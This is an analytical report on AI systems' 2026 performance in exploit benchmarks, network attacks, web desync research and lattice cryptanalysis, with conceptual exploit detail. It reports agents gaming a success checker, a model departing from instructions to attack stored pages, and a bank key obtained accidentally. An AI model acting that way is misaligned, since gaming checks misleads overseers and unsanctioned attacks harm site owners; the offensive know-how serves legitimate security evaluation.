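These are the best results from three runs, each limited to 300 rounds of reasoning and tool use. Agents can reach the faulty code in tier 5 mostly by reading the patch they are given. The drop between tiers 3 and 2 is much more informative. Publicly available models could often corrupt memory inside the heap sandbox but almost never escaped it. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, escaped on about half of the flaws and then usually took full control. Its runs cost an average of $204 each.

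The verifier here is ordinary software rather than an AI judge. For example, to test whether an agent can read any memory address, it hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test three times with memory arranged differently. Agents submitted 429 attempts containing fixed addresses, which would work only if the memory layout stayed the same, and none earned credit for those addresses.

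Small changes in the method still affect the results. Reminders to keep working or wrap up reduced Mythos Preview's full successes from 18 to 16, but it did not succeed on the same flaws each time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts 21 flaws on which it fully succeeded in at least one version of the test. GPT-5.5 gained one full success when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

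Published percentages can also mislead because the usual ExploitBench score, as Epoch AI explains, is the average share of the 16 capabilities a model achieves. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of 16 without reminders, or about 60 percent. The model took full control on only 44 percent of the flaws.

Mythos Preview seems to do better on ExploitBench than on the V8 part of ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench leaves the mitigations on. In ExploitGym it exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws (21 percent), and only 17 with mitigations on. This is probably because ExploitBench uses flaws that specialists know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, while ExploitGym includes many crashes found by automated testing. It probably also helps that ExploitBench supplies the patch and counts the best of three runs. The percentages from either benchmark are hard to interpret without knowing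 how its flaws were chosen.

Neither benchmark covers a complete attack. Full success in ExploitBench means controlling one browser tab, so an attacker would still need to escape the browser's main sandbox. Lee and Brumley also do not test whether the exploit would work on a slightly different version of Chrome or avoid detection.

### Newer models and newer flaws

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Several of the comparisons that some sceptics used to argue that it was no better than GPT-5.5 relied on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or on tests where models already scored close to the maximum.

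Later models have exceeded those results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, compares several of these models. The last column covers a new version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% | 39.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | – | – |
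| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% | – |

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which means that it ran its own code on all 41 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview in May. Its 42.4 percent on ExploitGym would be about two-thirds of the exploitable flaws if the earlier estimate is right. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company released Mythos 5.2 in November with better vulnerability discovery, so even the September scores may be out of date.

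These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Neowin reports an ExploitGym score of 25.95 percent for GPT-5.5, nearly twice the 13.4 percent that Wang and colleagues measured. Time limits may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues allowed two hours and OpenAI mentions a six-hour limit, which it removed for Astra and Sol.

OpenAI built the newer test because it worried that Astra had seen the older flaws, or descriptions of them, during training. Astra's score fell from 100 percent on the original test to 39 percent on the newer one. Memorisation may have helped on the original test, but the drop does not show by how much, because the newer test is also harder. It includes official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution at all. Sol scored 5.5 percent, partly because of the 300-round limit, and 11.5 percent when OpenAI loosened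 the limits.

Other tests on recent flaws suggest that the models' success is not mainly due to memorisation. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that postdate the models' training data. Agents received the program before and after the patch, but not its source code. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at about $2,000 each.

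The same researchers gave the model 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it built eight working exploits, the first in under an hour. Those exploits ran against the engine alone. Anthropic carried out both tests on its own models, as OpenAI did with Astra, but in the Windows test the researchers checked each exploit by running it on a fresh machine and seeing whether the user's permissions had changed.

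Cheng and colleagues extended this approach to smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Many flaws in these programs are logic flaws, and the agent had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated money. The contracts' flaws became public after the models' training data ended. Exploits of most logic flaws are not easy to check, but here the agent could check whether it had gained any money.

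### Attacks on simulated networks

The benchmarks above end once the agent's code runs. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the stages of an attack that follow. The institute, a UK government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

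Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial ones. Epoch AI notes that it later completed that network too, in three of ten attempts.

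This mainly tests whether an agent can combine known steps. The designers planted the weaknesses in a sequence, so an agent that completes the network has followed a chain they already knew. An agent that can do this can still be dangerous, because a long attack requires it to remember passwords it found earlier and keep track of which machine it controls.

The simulation also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it lacks the difficulty that Heelan expected to matter most. An agent can search by trial and error, much as it would on its own copy of QuickJS. The institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

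Later results give some support to Heelan's distinction. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found a sharp increase in overall ability, but the model scored 52 percent for evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI seems to disagree on that last point. In its own expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". An agent can attack a browser offline even when all its protections are on, but it can't do that to a company whose staff are watching the network. Heelan had asked AI companies to publish tests on difficult real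 targets, including the number of tokens used, even if the tests produced no exploits. OpenAI's announcement describes the successes but gives no count of tokens or failed attempts for these expert-led tests.

### Originality in the results

The verifiers in these tests check whether an exploit ran code, retrieved a secret or gave a user new permissions, so a textbook exploit scores the same as an original one. Someone has to read the exploits afterwards to judge whether any are original, and only a few researchers have published such analyses.

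Controlled tests have mostly found that AI agents reuse known techniques. In ExploitGym, agents got past address randomisation with an old approach, overwriting only part of an address and guessing a few remaining bits. They escaped the V8 heap sandbox by routes that Wang and colleagues trace to public write-ups from 2024, and one method they used against the Linux kernel had appeared in a public exploit from 2016. Lee and Brumley likewise saw agents recall general patterns, such as how to build an exploit primitive from a certain type of flaw, and apply them to the target code. They saw little sign of agents reproducing whole exploits from memory, but do not claim to have ruled this out in every case.

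Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2023-6702, a V8 flaw, is harder to explain as reuse. It worked almost every time, while the public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee told Cheng and colleagues that the model carried out the plan "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique."

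The model had apparently come up with an idea that no one had publicly documented, although at least two people had already thought of it. The result is a new exploit chain, and it might be a new technique if the approach works on other flaws. ExploitBench could not show whether it does, because it grades each exploit only on the flaw it was written for.

These benchmarks are also unlikely to produce a new class of attack, because the researchers supply the flaw and the goal. A model can still find new individual flaws by accident. During OpenAI's test on recent V8 flaws, for example, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the task.

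Under its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either write zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help or devise and carry out novel strategies for attacking hardened targets. It gave Astra that rating in September 2026, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws rather than any new strategy.

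## Searches for new attack techniques with AI

An agent that has to exploit a given flaw has little reason to invent a method if a known one works. Researchers who want to find out whether AI can produce new techniques therefore have to ask for them, then check that they work and haven't been published before. Two projects did this in 2026. In August, Kettle presented the HTTP Terminator, which invents ways to attack websites and tests them. In November, Anthropic published results its models had found in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

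### How the HTTP Terminator works

The system looks for desync attacks, in which a front-end and a back-end server place the end of a visitor's request at different points. Kettle focused on one consequence, response queue poisoning, because researchers had studied it less than the others. In HTTP/1, the older protocol that many sites still use between the two servers, responses carry no label showing which request they answer, so the front-end matches them to requests by order. If the back-end reads one request as two, it sends two responses. The front-end gives the extra one to the next visitor and matches later responses to the wrong requests too. An attacker can then collect other people's responses, which often contain session cookies (the tokens that keep a user logged in) or API keys (passwords that programs use).

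The HTTP Terminator copies Kettle's own way of working, in four stages:

- Ideation produces hypotheses, such as an input that might make the two servers disagree.
- Evaluation tries each hypothesis on live websites whose owners permit testing.
- Weaponization turns a trigger that works into a demonstrated attack on a particular site.
- The cascade uses each success as a starting point for further discoveries.

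Kettle had always done the last step without thinking about it, and realized it was important only after the system logged how each finding led to the next.

### A test with an unpublished technique

Before building the ideation stage, Kettle wanted a task that was hard for the best models, and chose the unpublished method for detecting how a front-end server alters requests.

An outsider cannot see the altered request, but almost every server rejects a header (one labelled line of a request) above a certain length. Kettle uses this limit to measure the changes, padding a header until the back-end rejects it. In one example the limit was 64,040 characters. When Kettle swapped two ordinary characters for an unusual pair, the limit fell to 64,030, so the front-end must have been expanding that pair by ten bytes.

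Kettle first asked the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models how to detect when a front-end server is altering its input. None of their answers included the ruler. The success rate rose to 5 percent when Kettle asked about one specific kind of alteration and ruled out the most obvious answer.

Kettle then gave the models a hint, the earlier trick that had led to the ruler. That trick tests whether a server tries to look up a web address by sending one name just within the permitted length and one just over it, then comparing the response times. With this hint, the models' success rate fell back to 0. Their attempts focused on the timing and missed the transferable idea of using a length limit to learn something hidden. Shortly before publishing, Kettle repeated the test with newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 30 percent of the time with the hint.

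Kettle does not report the number of attempts, so the drop from 5 percent to 0 could be partly chance. The rise to 30 percent is less likely to be. Kettle had invented the ruler by adapting the old trick, and a newer model could now often make the same step. But someone who already knew the answer had helped it by narrowing the question and picking the right hint, which nobody can do for a technique that is still unknown.

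Even a 5 percent success rate is useful, however, if ideas are cheap and a machine can discard the bad ones.

### From 138 documents to 700 vulnerable sites

Kettle's first open-ended request for triggers had mostly returned old ones, and repeating it 10,000 times would not have produced 10,000 new ideas. Human researchers often read technical standards for inspiration, so Kettle gave the system 138 of them, covering the web and email. To keep the models from focusing on irrelevant context, Kettle split the documents into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences, then had a model invent one to five triggers inspired by each fragment. Removing duplicates left 30,000 candidates.

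The system tested candidate triggers on 30,000 websites, sending each site less than one request per second. It first sends an ordinary request that always gets the same response. It then sends a candidate trigger over a separate connection and checks whether the response to the ordinary request changes. One visitor's request should never affect the response to another's, so a change suggests that the separation between their requests has failed.

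This check makes no assumptions about how the separation fails, so it can detect kinds of desync that Kettle has never seen. Kettle considers the check's design the most important part of the project. It must be strict enough that false alarms don't hide the discoveries, but loose enough to detect what its designer didn't expect.

The system found roughly 700 vulnerable targets. Some of the 30,000 triggers were old, and Kettle does not say how many of the targets were vulnerable only to new triggers. The total therefore shows how many targets the whole collection affects, and the individual triggers are better evidence of originality.

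The most successful attack came from a remark in an old web standard about a label for responses that contain several pieces of a file. The model put the label on a request instead. Kettle would not have paid much attention to the remark, because the label belongs on responses and he had never seen that type of header cause a desync. The model's full design, which hid the attack after the last piece, failed on every site. A simpler version that kept only the label exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's. It counts as a new technique because it works on several unrelated kinds of server.

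There is a weaker case for calling other triggers new techniques. One worked on a single website, which had an unusual combination of Microsoft and Akamai servers, so it is at most a new instance. Kettle also lists a disguised form of chunked encoding among the more original triggers, but it is a variation on the 2019 attacks. Another trigger, which combines an old version of HTTP with a label for compressed data, worked on quite a few sites. Paolo Arnolfo, a collaborator of Kettle's, used it to reach an airport's internal pages for managing flights, passengers and luggage. It worked there because of a flaw in F5's BIG-IP, a product that sits in front of web servers. If the other sites used the same product, this trigger is also closer to a new instance than to a new technique.

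### The dangling byte

The models were much worse at exploiting triggers than at inventing them. HTTP/1 allows a visitor to send several requests in a row and get several responses, and the agents kept mistaking this normal behaviour for a vulnerability. Untrained human testers make the same mistake. Better instructions did not help, so Kettle changed the agents' tools to prevent it.

Kettle also moved the decision about whether an attack had succeeded from the model to fixed code. The agents found ways around that too, for example by describing the victim's expected response in a way that also matched the attacker's own response. After Kettle closed these loopholes, the system produced no false positives.

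This is the reverse of the pattern with memory flaws, possibly because the agent cannot practise offline on its own copy of the target. It has to guess what two remote servers are doing from their responses.

The agents did better when Kettle gave them one well-defined problem. Response queue poisoning often fails because the two responses arrive so close together that the front-end detects the extra data and closes the connection. The only known remedy was to send a very large number of requests as fast as possible, but this often failed and could overload the site. Kettle asked an agent for ways to make the attack more reliable. The agent suggested sixteen, and the system tested all of them on every target.

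The agent's one successful proposal was to leave the hidden request one byte short. The back-end then waits for the missing byte until the next visitor's request arrives, so it sends the second response exactly when the front-end expects one. Kettle calls this the dangling-byte technique. It was extremely effective on every target whose back-end accepted any type of request.

The dangling byte counts as a new technique because it works on many sites and makes an unreliable attack reliable. The fifteen failures are harder to interpret. They surprised Kettle, who was about to investigate them but turned to another idea first. A bug elsewhere in the system was hiding working triggers at the time, so some of the fifteen may have failed for similar reasons.

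### Discoveries that began with bugs

Several of the later discoveries started with mistakes in the test harness, the software that sends the triggers and records the responses. In one case the harness garbled a trigger, which made an investment website leak part of its memory. The harness was checking only for desyncs, but the leak happened to change the site's response in a way that triggered an alert. Kettle realised that the system was causing many kinds of dangerous behaviour and failing to detect most of them, and added a check for responses that mixed text with binary data.

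The new check led to a server that answered one request with two different responses, which Kettle calls response forking. It could be a new class of desync attack because, unlike the others, it does not depend on a disagreement about the length of a message. But it did not allow response queue poisoning on that server, and Kettle has not found another site where it does, so the class is hypothetical for now.

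While looking for a better example, Kettle added more checks, and one of them caught an unexpected desync. A model had departed from its instructions and written an attack meant to corrupt a site's stored pages. That attack failed, but a random change the harness made to its triggers helped turn it into a working desync. The cause was a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server that now has a patch and a CVE number. The finding is a new instance on the four grades.

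The most productive bug had been suppressing results. The steps that led to its discovery began when the software company BeyondTrust asked how to reproduce a flaw in its products. While working on an answer, Kettle thought of a new warning sign, which was a server sending two responses to what was unambiguously one request. The system soon flagged a server belonging to Meta, but only because a different bug had marked a malformed request that stated its length twice as unambiguous. Kettle found that the server treated any request that stated its length twice as empty, even if both figures were identical and correct.

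Arnolfo and another collaborator, Francesco Mariani, scanned for this behaviour and used it against a company's login server. Kettle wondered why the HTTP Terminator had missed that server, and discovered that the harness had been breaking every request that had two matching lengths. Once Kettle fixed the harness, triggers that the models had invented months earlier began to work. Kettle later found that the system had used one of them against most of a bank's public infrastructure and had accidentally obtained a long-lived API key belonging to the bank.

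One of the original 2005 methods relied on two different lengths. Two identical lengths don't seem to conflict, which may be why specialists had overlooked them. Kettle counts the use of identical lengths as a new pattern of desync. It worked against more than one target, so it also meets the test for a new technique.

### Shared-Parser Confusion

Kettle had analysed all of those findings personally, and then tried to automate the analysis. A model received the evidence for each finding and the fragment that had inspired it, and had to explain the behaviour and identify what else the explanation might make possible. It made small connections but had difficulty with larger ones that Kettle could see. The new triggers it suggested led only to minor findings, perhaps because the 30,000 existing ones already covered most of the possibilities.

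The model also suggested attacks that were not desyncs, and Kettle reviewed these by hand. Two of them are leads with no demonstrated harm. One concerns servers that copy part of a request into the first line of their response without checking it, and the other concerns caches that might store a fragment of a page as if it were the whole page.

The third idea came from the trigger that had exposed 200 sites. The model wrote that the rule about the label was intended for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests. It sometimes also suggested that a request could exploit any feature meant for handling responses. Kettle saw that this was important and named it Shared-Parser Confusion. The idea explained some odd behaviour Kettle had seen before, such as servers that process an instruction to set a cookie when it arrives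 in a request.

Kettle considers Orange Tsai's earlier attack on Apache only a partial overlap. That attack relied on a rule that lets a program behind the web server reply with another local address, which the server then processes. Both attacks therefore misuse code meant for handling responses. The model added a general reason to expect more attacks of the same kind.

There is little evidence so far that Shared-Parser Confusion is a general class of attack. Its one widely demonstrated example is the trigger that inspired it. Orange Tsai's attack could count as a second example, which would strengthen the case that the class is general but weaken the case that the HTTP Terminator discovered it. The trigger is a new technique either way. Whether the idea behind it counts as a new class depends on what other researchers can build with it.

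### What the system did alone

Kettle says AI can "absolutely" do new security research autonomously. The records of the individual discoveries support this more strongly for some results than for others.

| Result | Grade | What the system did | What people did after building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response label on a request | New technique | Invented the trigger and confirmed it on more than 200 sites | Nothing essential |
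| Dangling byte | New technique | Suggested it and tested it on every target | Chose the problem |
| Two identical lengths | New technique | Invented the triggers | Noticed the behaviour and repaired the harness that was hiding it |
| Apache Traffic Server flaw | New instance | Produced the trigger by luck | Added the check that caught it |
| Response forking | Possible new class, not yet exploited | Produced the trigger | Added the check and worked out what the server was doing |
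| Shared-Parser Confusion | Possible new class | Suggested the idea | Recognised its importance and validated it |

Kettle lists the identical lengths among the results that the system "autonomously invented and proved". The models invented those triggers alone, but the system could not have proved them until a person repaired it. More general discoveries tended to depend more on Kettle's judgement. The system produced no new class without help, whereas Kettle had introduced several a year earlier in *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*.

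"Alone" also leaves out a great deal of preparation. Kettle used years of experience with desync attacks to choose the topic, design the check and decide which documents the models should read. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, called the HTTP findings good but thought the bigger lesson was the method of using AI as a research partner. Kettle comes to a similar conclusion and recommends keeping a researcher involved in exactly one stage, the cascade.

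A new trigger does not necessarily need a new fix. Kettle recommends that sites switch from HTTP/1 to HTTP/2 or later between their servers, which is the same fix as for the older desync attacks.

### Lattices and the secrets they hide

Anthropic's search was mathematical and involved no websites. Much of today's encryption depends on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, such as factoring very large numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web browsers already support ML-KEM and that Signal and iMessage use it to protect messages.

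A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The problem behind both standards, called learning with errors, looks much like school algebra. The user publishes a table of numbers A and a list of results b, where

b = As + e

In this equation, s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Anyone could find s by eliminating one unknown at a time if there were no errors, but each step combines the errors until they hide the answer. Recovering s is then equivalent to finding the grid point closest to b, which is very hard in so many dimensions.

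In an unstructured lattice, every number in A is independent, so the table is large and the system is slow. In a structured lattice, A consists of n-by-n blocks, and a single list of n numbers determines each block. This saves a lot of space but gives A a regular pattern that an attacker might be able to use. In both standards n is 256, and the stronger versions have more blocks. The number of blocks along one side is called the rank, k.

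Cryptographers had worried about this pattern for years. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people in 2022 why they did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. But Ryan explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignored the pattern and treated structured lattices like unstructured ones.

### What the new attack does

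Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find it. The four papers of 30 November go further. Their main result is a quantum algorithm that uses the pattern in certain structured lattices to recover the secret in quasi-polynomial time. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company used unreleased Claude models for this work.

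Computer scientists classify algorithms by how fast their running time grows with the size of the problem, n. Polynomial time, such as n^3, grows slowly enough that large problems often remain manageable. Exponential time, such as 2^n, soon becomes impractical, so designers of encryption systems want attacks to take that long. Quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), lies between the two but is much closer to polynomial. Here log n is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach n.

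| n | Polynomial: n^3 | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log n) | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

The table shows only how the three types of formula grow. It does not show the cost of the real attack, which is far higher. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring some smaller factors, as

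n^(poly(k) log n)

where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic had shown the results to several of them two weeks before publication.

The attack's method is new because its speed comes from structure that earlier practical attacks did not use. Ryan calls it "a new line of attack" that cryptographers will have to explore. Other researchers had been working on related problems. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (September 2026) gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a variant of learning with errors and extends an earlier procedure. In that variant, the attacker receives the errors as special quantum states. Someone attacking ML-KEM has only ordinary numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

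Anthropic's algorithm is a new technique on the four grades. It applies to a whole family of lattices and exploits a weakness that people had suspected but not known how to use in this way.

### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA survive

The algorithm has an advantage only when n is extremely large. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. For comparison, trying every key of a common 128-bit cipher takes 2^128 attempts. Older attacks on the two standards need far less computation than the new one, but they are still far beyond practical reach.

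The running-time formula shows another reason. It can be rewritten as

2^(poly(k) × (log n)^2)

The new attack is most effective when k is fixed and n grows, because (log n)^2 increases slowly. The standards instead keep n at 256, so (log n)^2 is always 64, and raise k to increase security. Raising k makes poly(k) larger, and the computation the attack needs grows exponentially with poly(k).

This detail changed how Aaronson described the result. Before the paper came out, he wrote that structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the attack posed no imminent danger. After it appeared, he added that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computing resources needed for a higher rank. Michael Tsai (2026) quotes this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

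As Ryan points out, Anthropic also states in its paper that the attack is not practical against ML-KEM or ML-DSA. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. CIRG advises against waiting because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

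Specialists disagree more about what the result means for the future. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) finds the result reassuring because it suggests that AI companies have been trying to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they have found. Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommends that NIST approve more systems with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient.

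Valsorda's argument depends on knowing how hard the companies tried, because a failed search is good evidence only if it was thorough. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each. Anthropic did report that it found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The same search produced a new attack and, for defenders, findings that strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

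AI companies have also made discoveries about cryptography that they have not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the methods are new. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies said several companies had disclosed findings that affect some systems in current use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

### Live servers and machine-checked proofs

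Both projects had the kind of automatic check that Heelan considered essential, but the two checks covered different things.

Anthropic's papers come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A person still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean proofs, carries a notice that people must do this check, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests when an AI has written the code. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a list of where its formal statements differ from its papers.

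The proof covers every lattice of the right type, including sizes that nobody will ever use. No existing quantum computer could run the algorithm, so a proof was the only way to confirm it. But a proof about growth does not show what computing resources an attack on a particular system would need, so CIRG estimated those separately after using AI models to optimise the attack.

A successful test on a live website shows that the attack works on a real system, including any odd settings that its owners have forgotten about. It does not show why the attack works or how many other servers are vulnerable. The result is also hard to repeat because owners repair their sites, whereas anyone can rerun a Lean proof years later. Live tests can also affect real people, as the bank's stolen key illustrates.

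The website check flagged any unexpected change in a response, so Kettle could learn something from garbled triggers and from models that did not follow instructions. Lean does not offer this advantage. It only accepts or rejects the proof of a statement that somebody has already written down, and a garbled proof normally fails.

Neither check shows whether an idea is original. Anthropic's result received more independent scrutiny for originality than Kettle's, because the CIRG members who examined it are cryptographers from outside the company. They could compare it with decades of published attacks on a well-defined mathematical problem, while web attacks have no comparable record.

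## Flaws that AI has found in widely used software

The HTTP Terminator and the lattice project were searches for new methods. Most AI security work in 2026 had the more ordinary aim of finding unknown flaws in software that people already use.

Before announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic tested it in this way, largely to rule out memorised answers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Each agent started from a different file so that hundreds of them would not report the same bug, and the files the model had rated most promising went first. A final agent discarded findings that were correct but trivial.

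### Three old flaws

OpenBSD is an operating system with a strong reputation for security, and many firewalls run it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that can be used to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections.

When one computer sends data to another, the recipient confirms which numbered bytes have arrived. It can confirm separate ranges, so the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked the end of each confirmed range but not the start, an omission that was usually harmless. The model then found that the code would write to an invalid address if one confirmation removed the only gap on the list and also added a new one. This can't happen with normal values, because the start of the range would have to be below one number and above a larger one. But the code compared byte numbers by subtracting them, and a start far outside the normal range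 made the subtraction overflow, so both comparisons came out true. An attacker could send such a value because the code didn't check the start of the range.

Missing range checks, integer overflows and null pointers (addresses that point to nothing) are all well-known programming mistakes. The crash needs all three, so they would probably count as one vulnerability under the CVE rules. On the four grades, it is a new instance. It lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it. The run that found it cost less than $50, although nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

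The flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was simpler and much more dangerous. It was almost the same mistake as the overlong user name. The code that shares files over a network copies part of a visitor's message into a 96-byte space but accepts up to 400 bytes. Two usual mitigations were missing. The compiler added stack cookies only to functions that store text in a certain way, and the programmers had declared this space as a list of numbers, so this function had none. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at a predictable address, so an attacker does not need a leak to find it.

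Mythos Preview exploited the flaw with return-oriented programming, a technique from 2007. Its sequence was over 1,000 bytes long and only 200 would fit, so the model split the work across six messages. Anyone on the internet could then take full control of a vulnerable server without a password. Nobody helped the model after the first request, whereas an outside company that exploited the same flaw with Opus 4.6 had to guide it. The flaw is a new instance of a known type. It had survived for 17 years, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that such flaws survive because people assume somebody has already checked the code.

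A third flaw was in FFmpeg, which many video services use. The program numbers the slices of each video frame and stores those numbers in a table whose largest possible entry, 65,535, also means "empty". If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, and the program mistakes an empty entry for a real neighbour and writes outside its memory. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg for years, feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes, but normal video never comes close to that many slices. This is another new instance, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit.

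### Chains against Linux and web browsers

Anthropic also reported nearly a dozen working attacks on Linux that combine two, three or four flaws. In one, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, and the second let the model read an important structure. The third was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The model filled memory with data of its choice, a known method called heap spraying, so that the right structure was in place when the faulty write happened. This gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The attack combined known kinds of flaws in a new sequence.

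All the successful Linux attacks started from an account on the machine. The model also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working exploit for them.

Since most of these flaws were unpatched or only just patched, Carlini and colleagues explained two attacks on older ones instead. They gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and succeeded in exploiting more than half of those. In one of the two published attacks, a protection blocked the usual way of locating a particular object, so the model made the kernel read its own working memory at a moment when the object's address was stored there. The model then prepared a block of data that the network scheduler would treat as a queue and the code that manages permissions would treat as an administrator's credentials. The whole attack took less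 than a day and cost under $2,000.

This exploit is more inventive than the FreeBSD one, and part of it might work elsewhere. But Anthropic showed it working only on the flaws and the Linux version it was built for, so it is a new chain. Its originality is also harder to establish, because the model had sometimes used published walkthroughs when it attacked older flaws.

The most elaborate browser attack used four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Browsers turn JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, so the layout of memory keeps changing. Mythos Preview found ways to read and write memory in several browsers and combined them into a heap spray without help. Researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One result was a web page that could write to the operating system's kernel, so people helped build at least one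 of the longest chains.

Anthropic withheld the details because nobody had patched the browser flaws. It published hashes, short codes that will later let anyone confirm that the company already had particular documents in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about what a document contains. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the techniques were "well understood" and that only the flaws and the ways of chaining them were new. That judgement is fairly credible, since a company promoting a model has little reason to understate the model's originality.

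### Where Anthropic looked

The search method may partly explain why no new classes of flaws were found. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory corruption, because a standard tool can confirm it reliably and they knew how to exploit it. This works well for finding familiar kinds of flaws, but an unknown kind might not trigger the tool at all. The model also reported many logic flaws, including a way around certificate checks in a cryptography library, but the researchers had no equally reliable way to confirm them.

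The public also saw only a small selection of the flaws. In April, more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched. Anthropic said it had found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them, so the total depends on the remaining reports being about as accurate.

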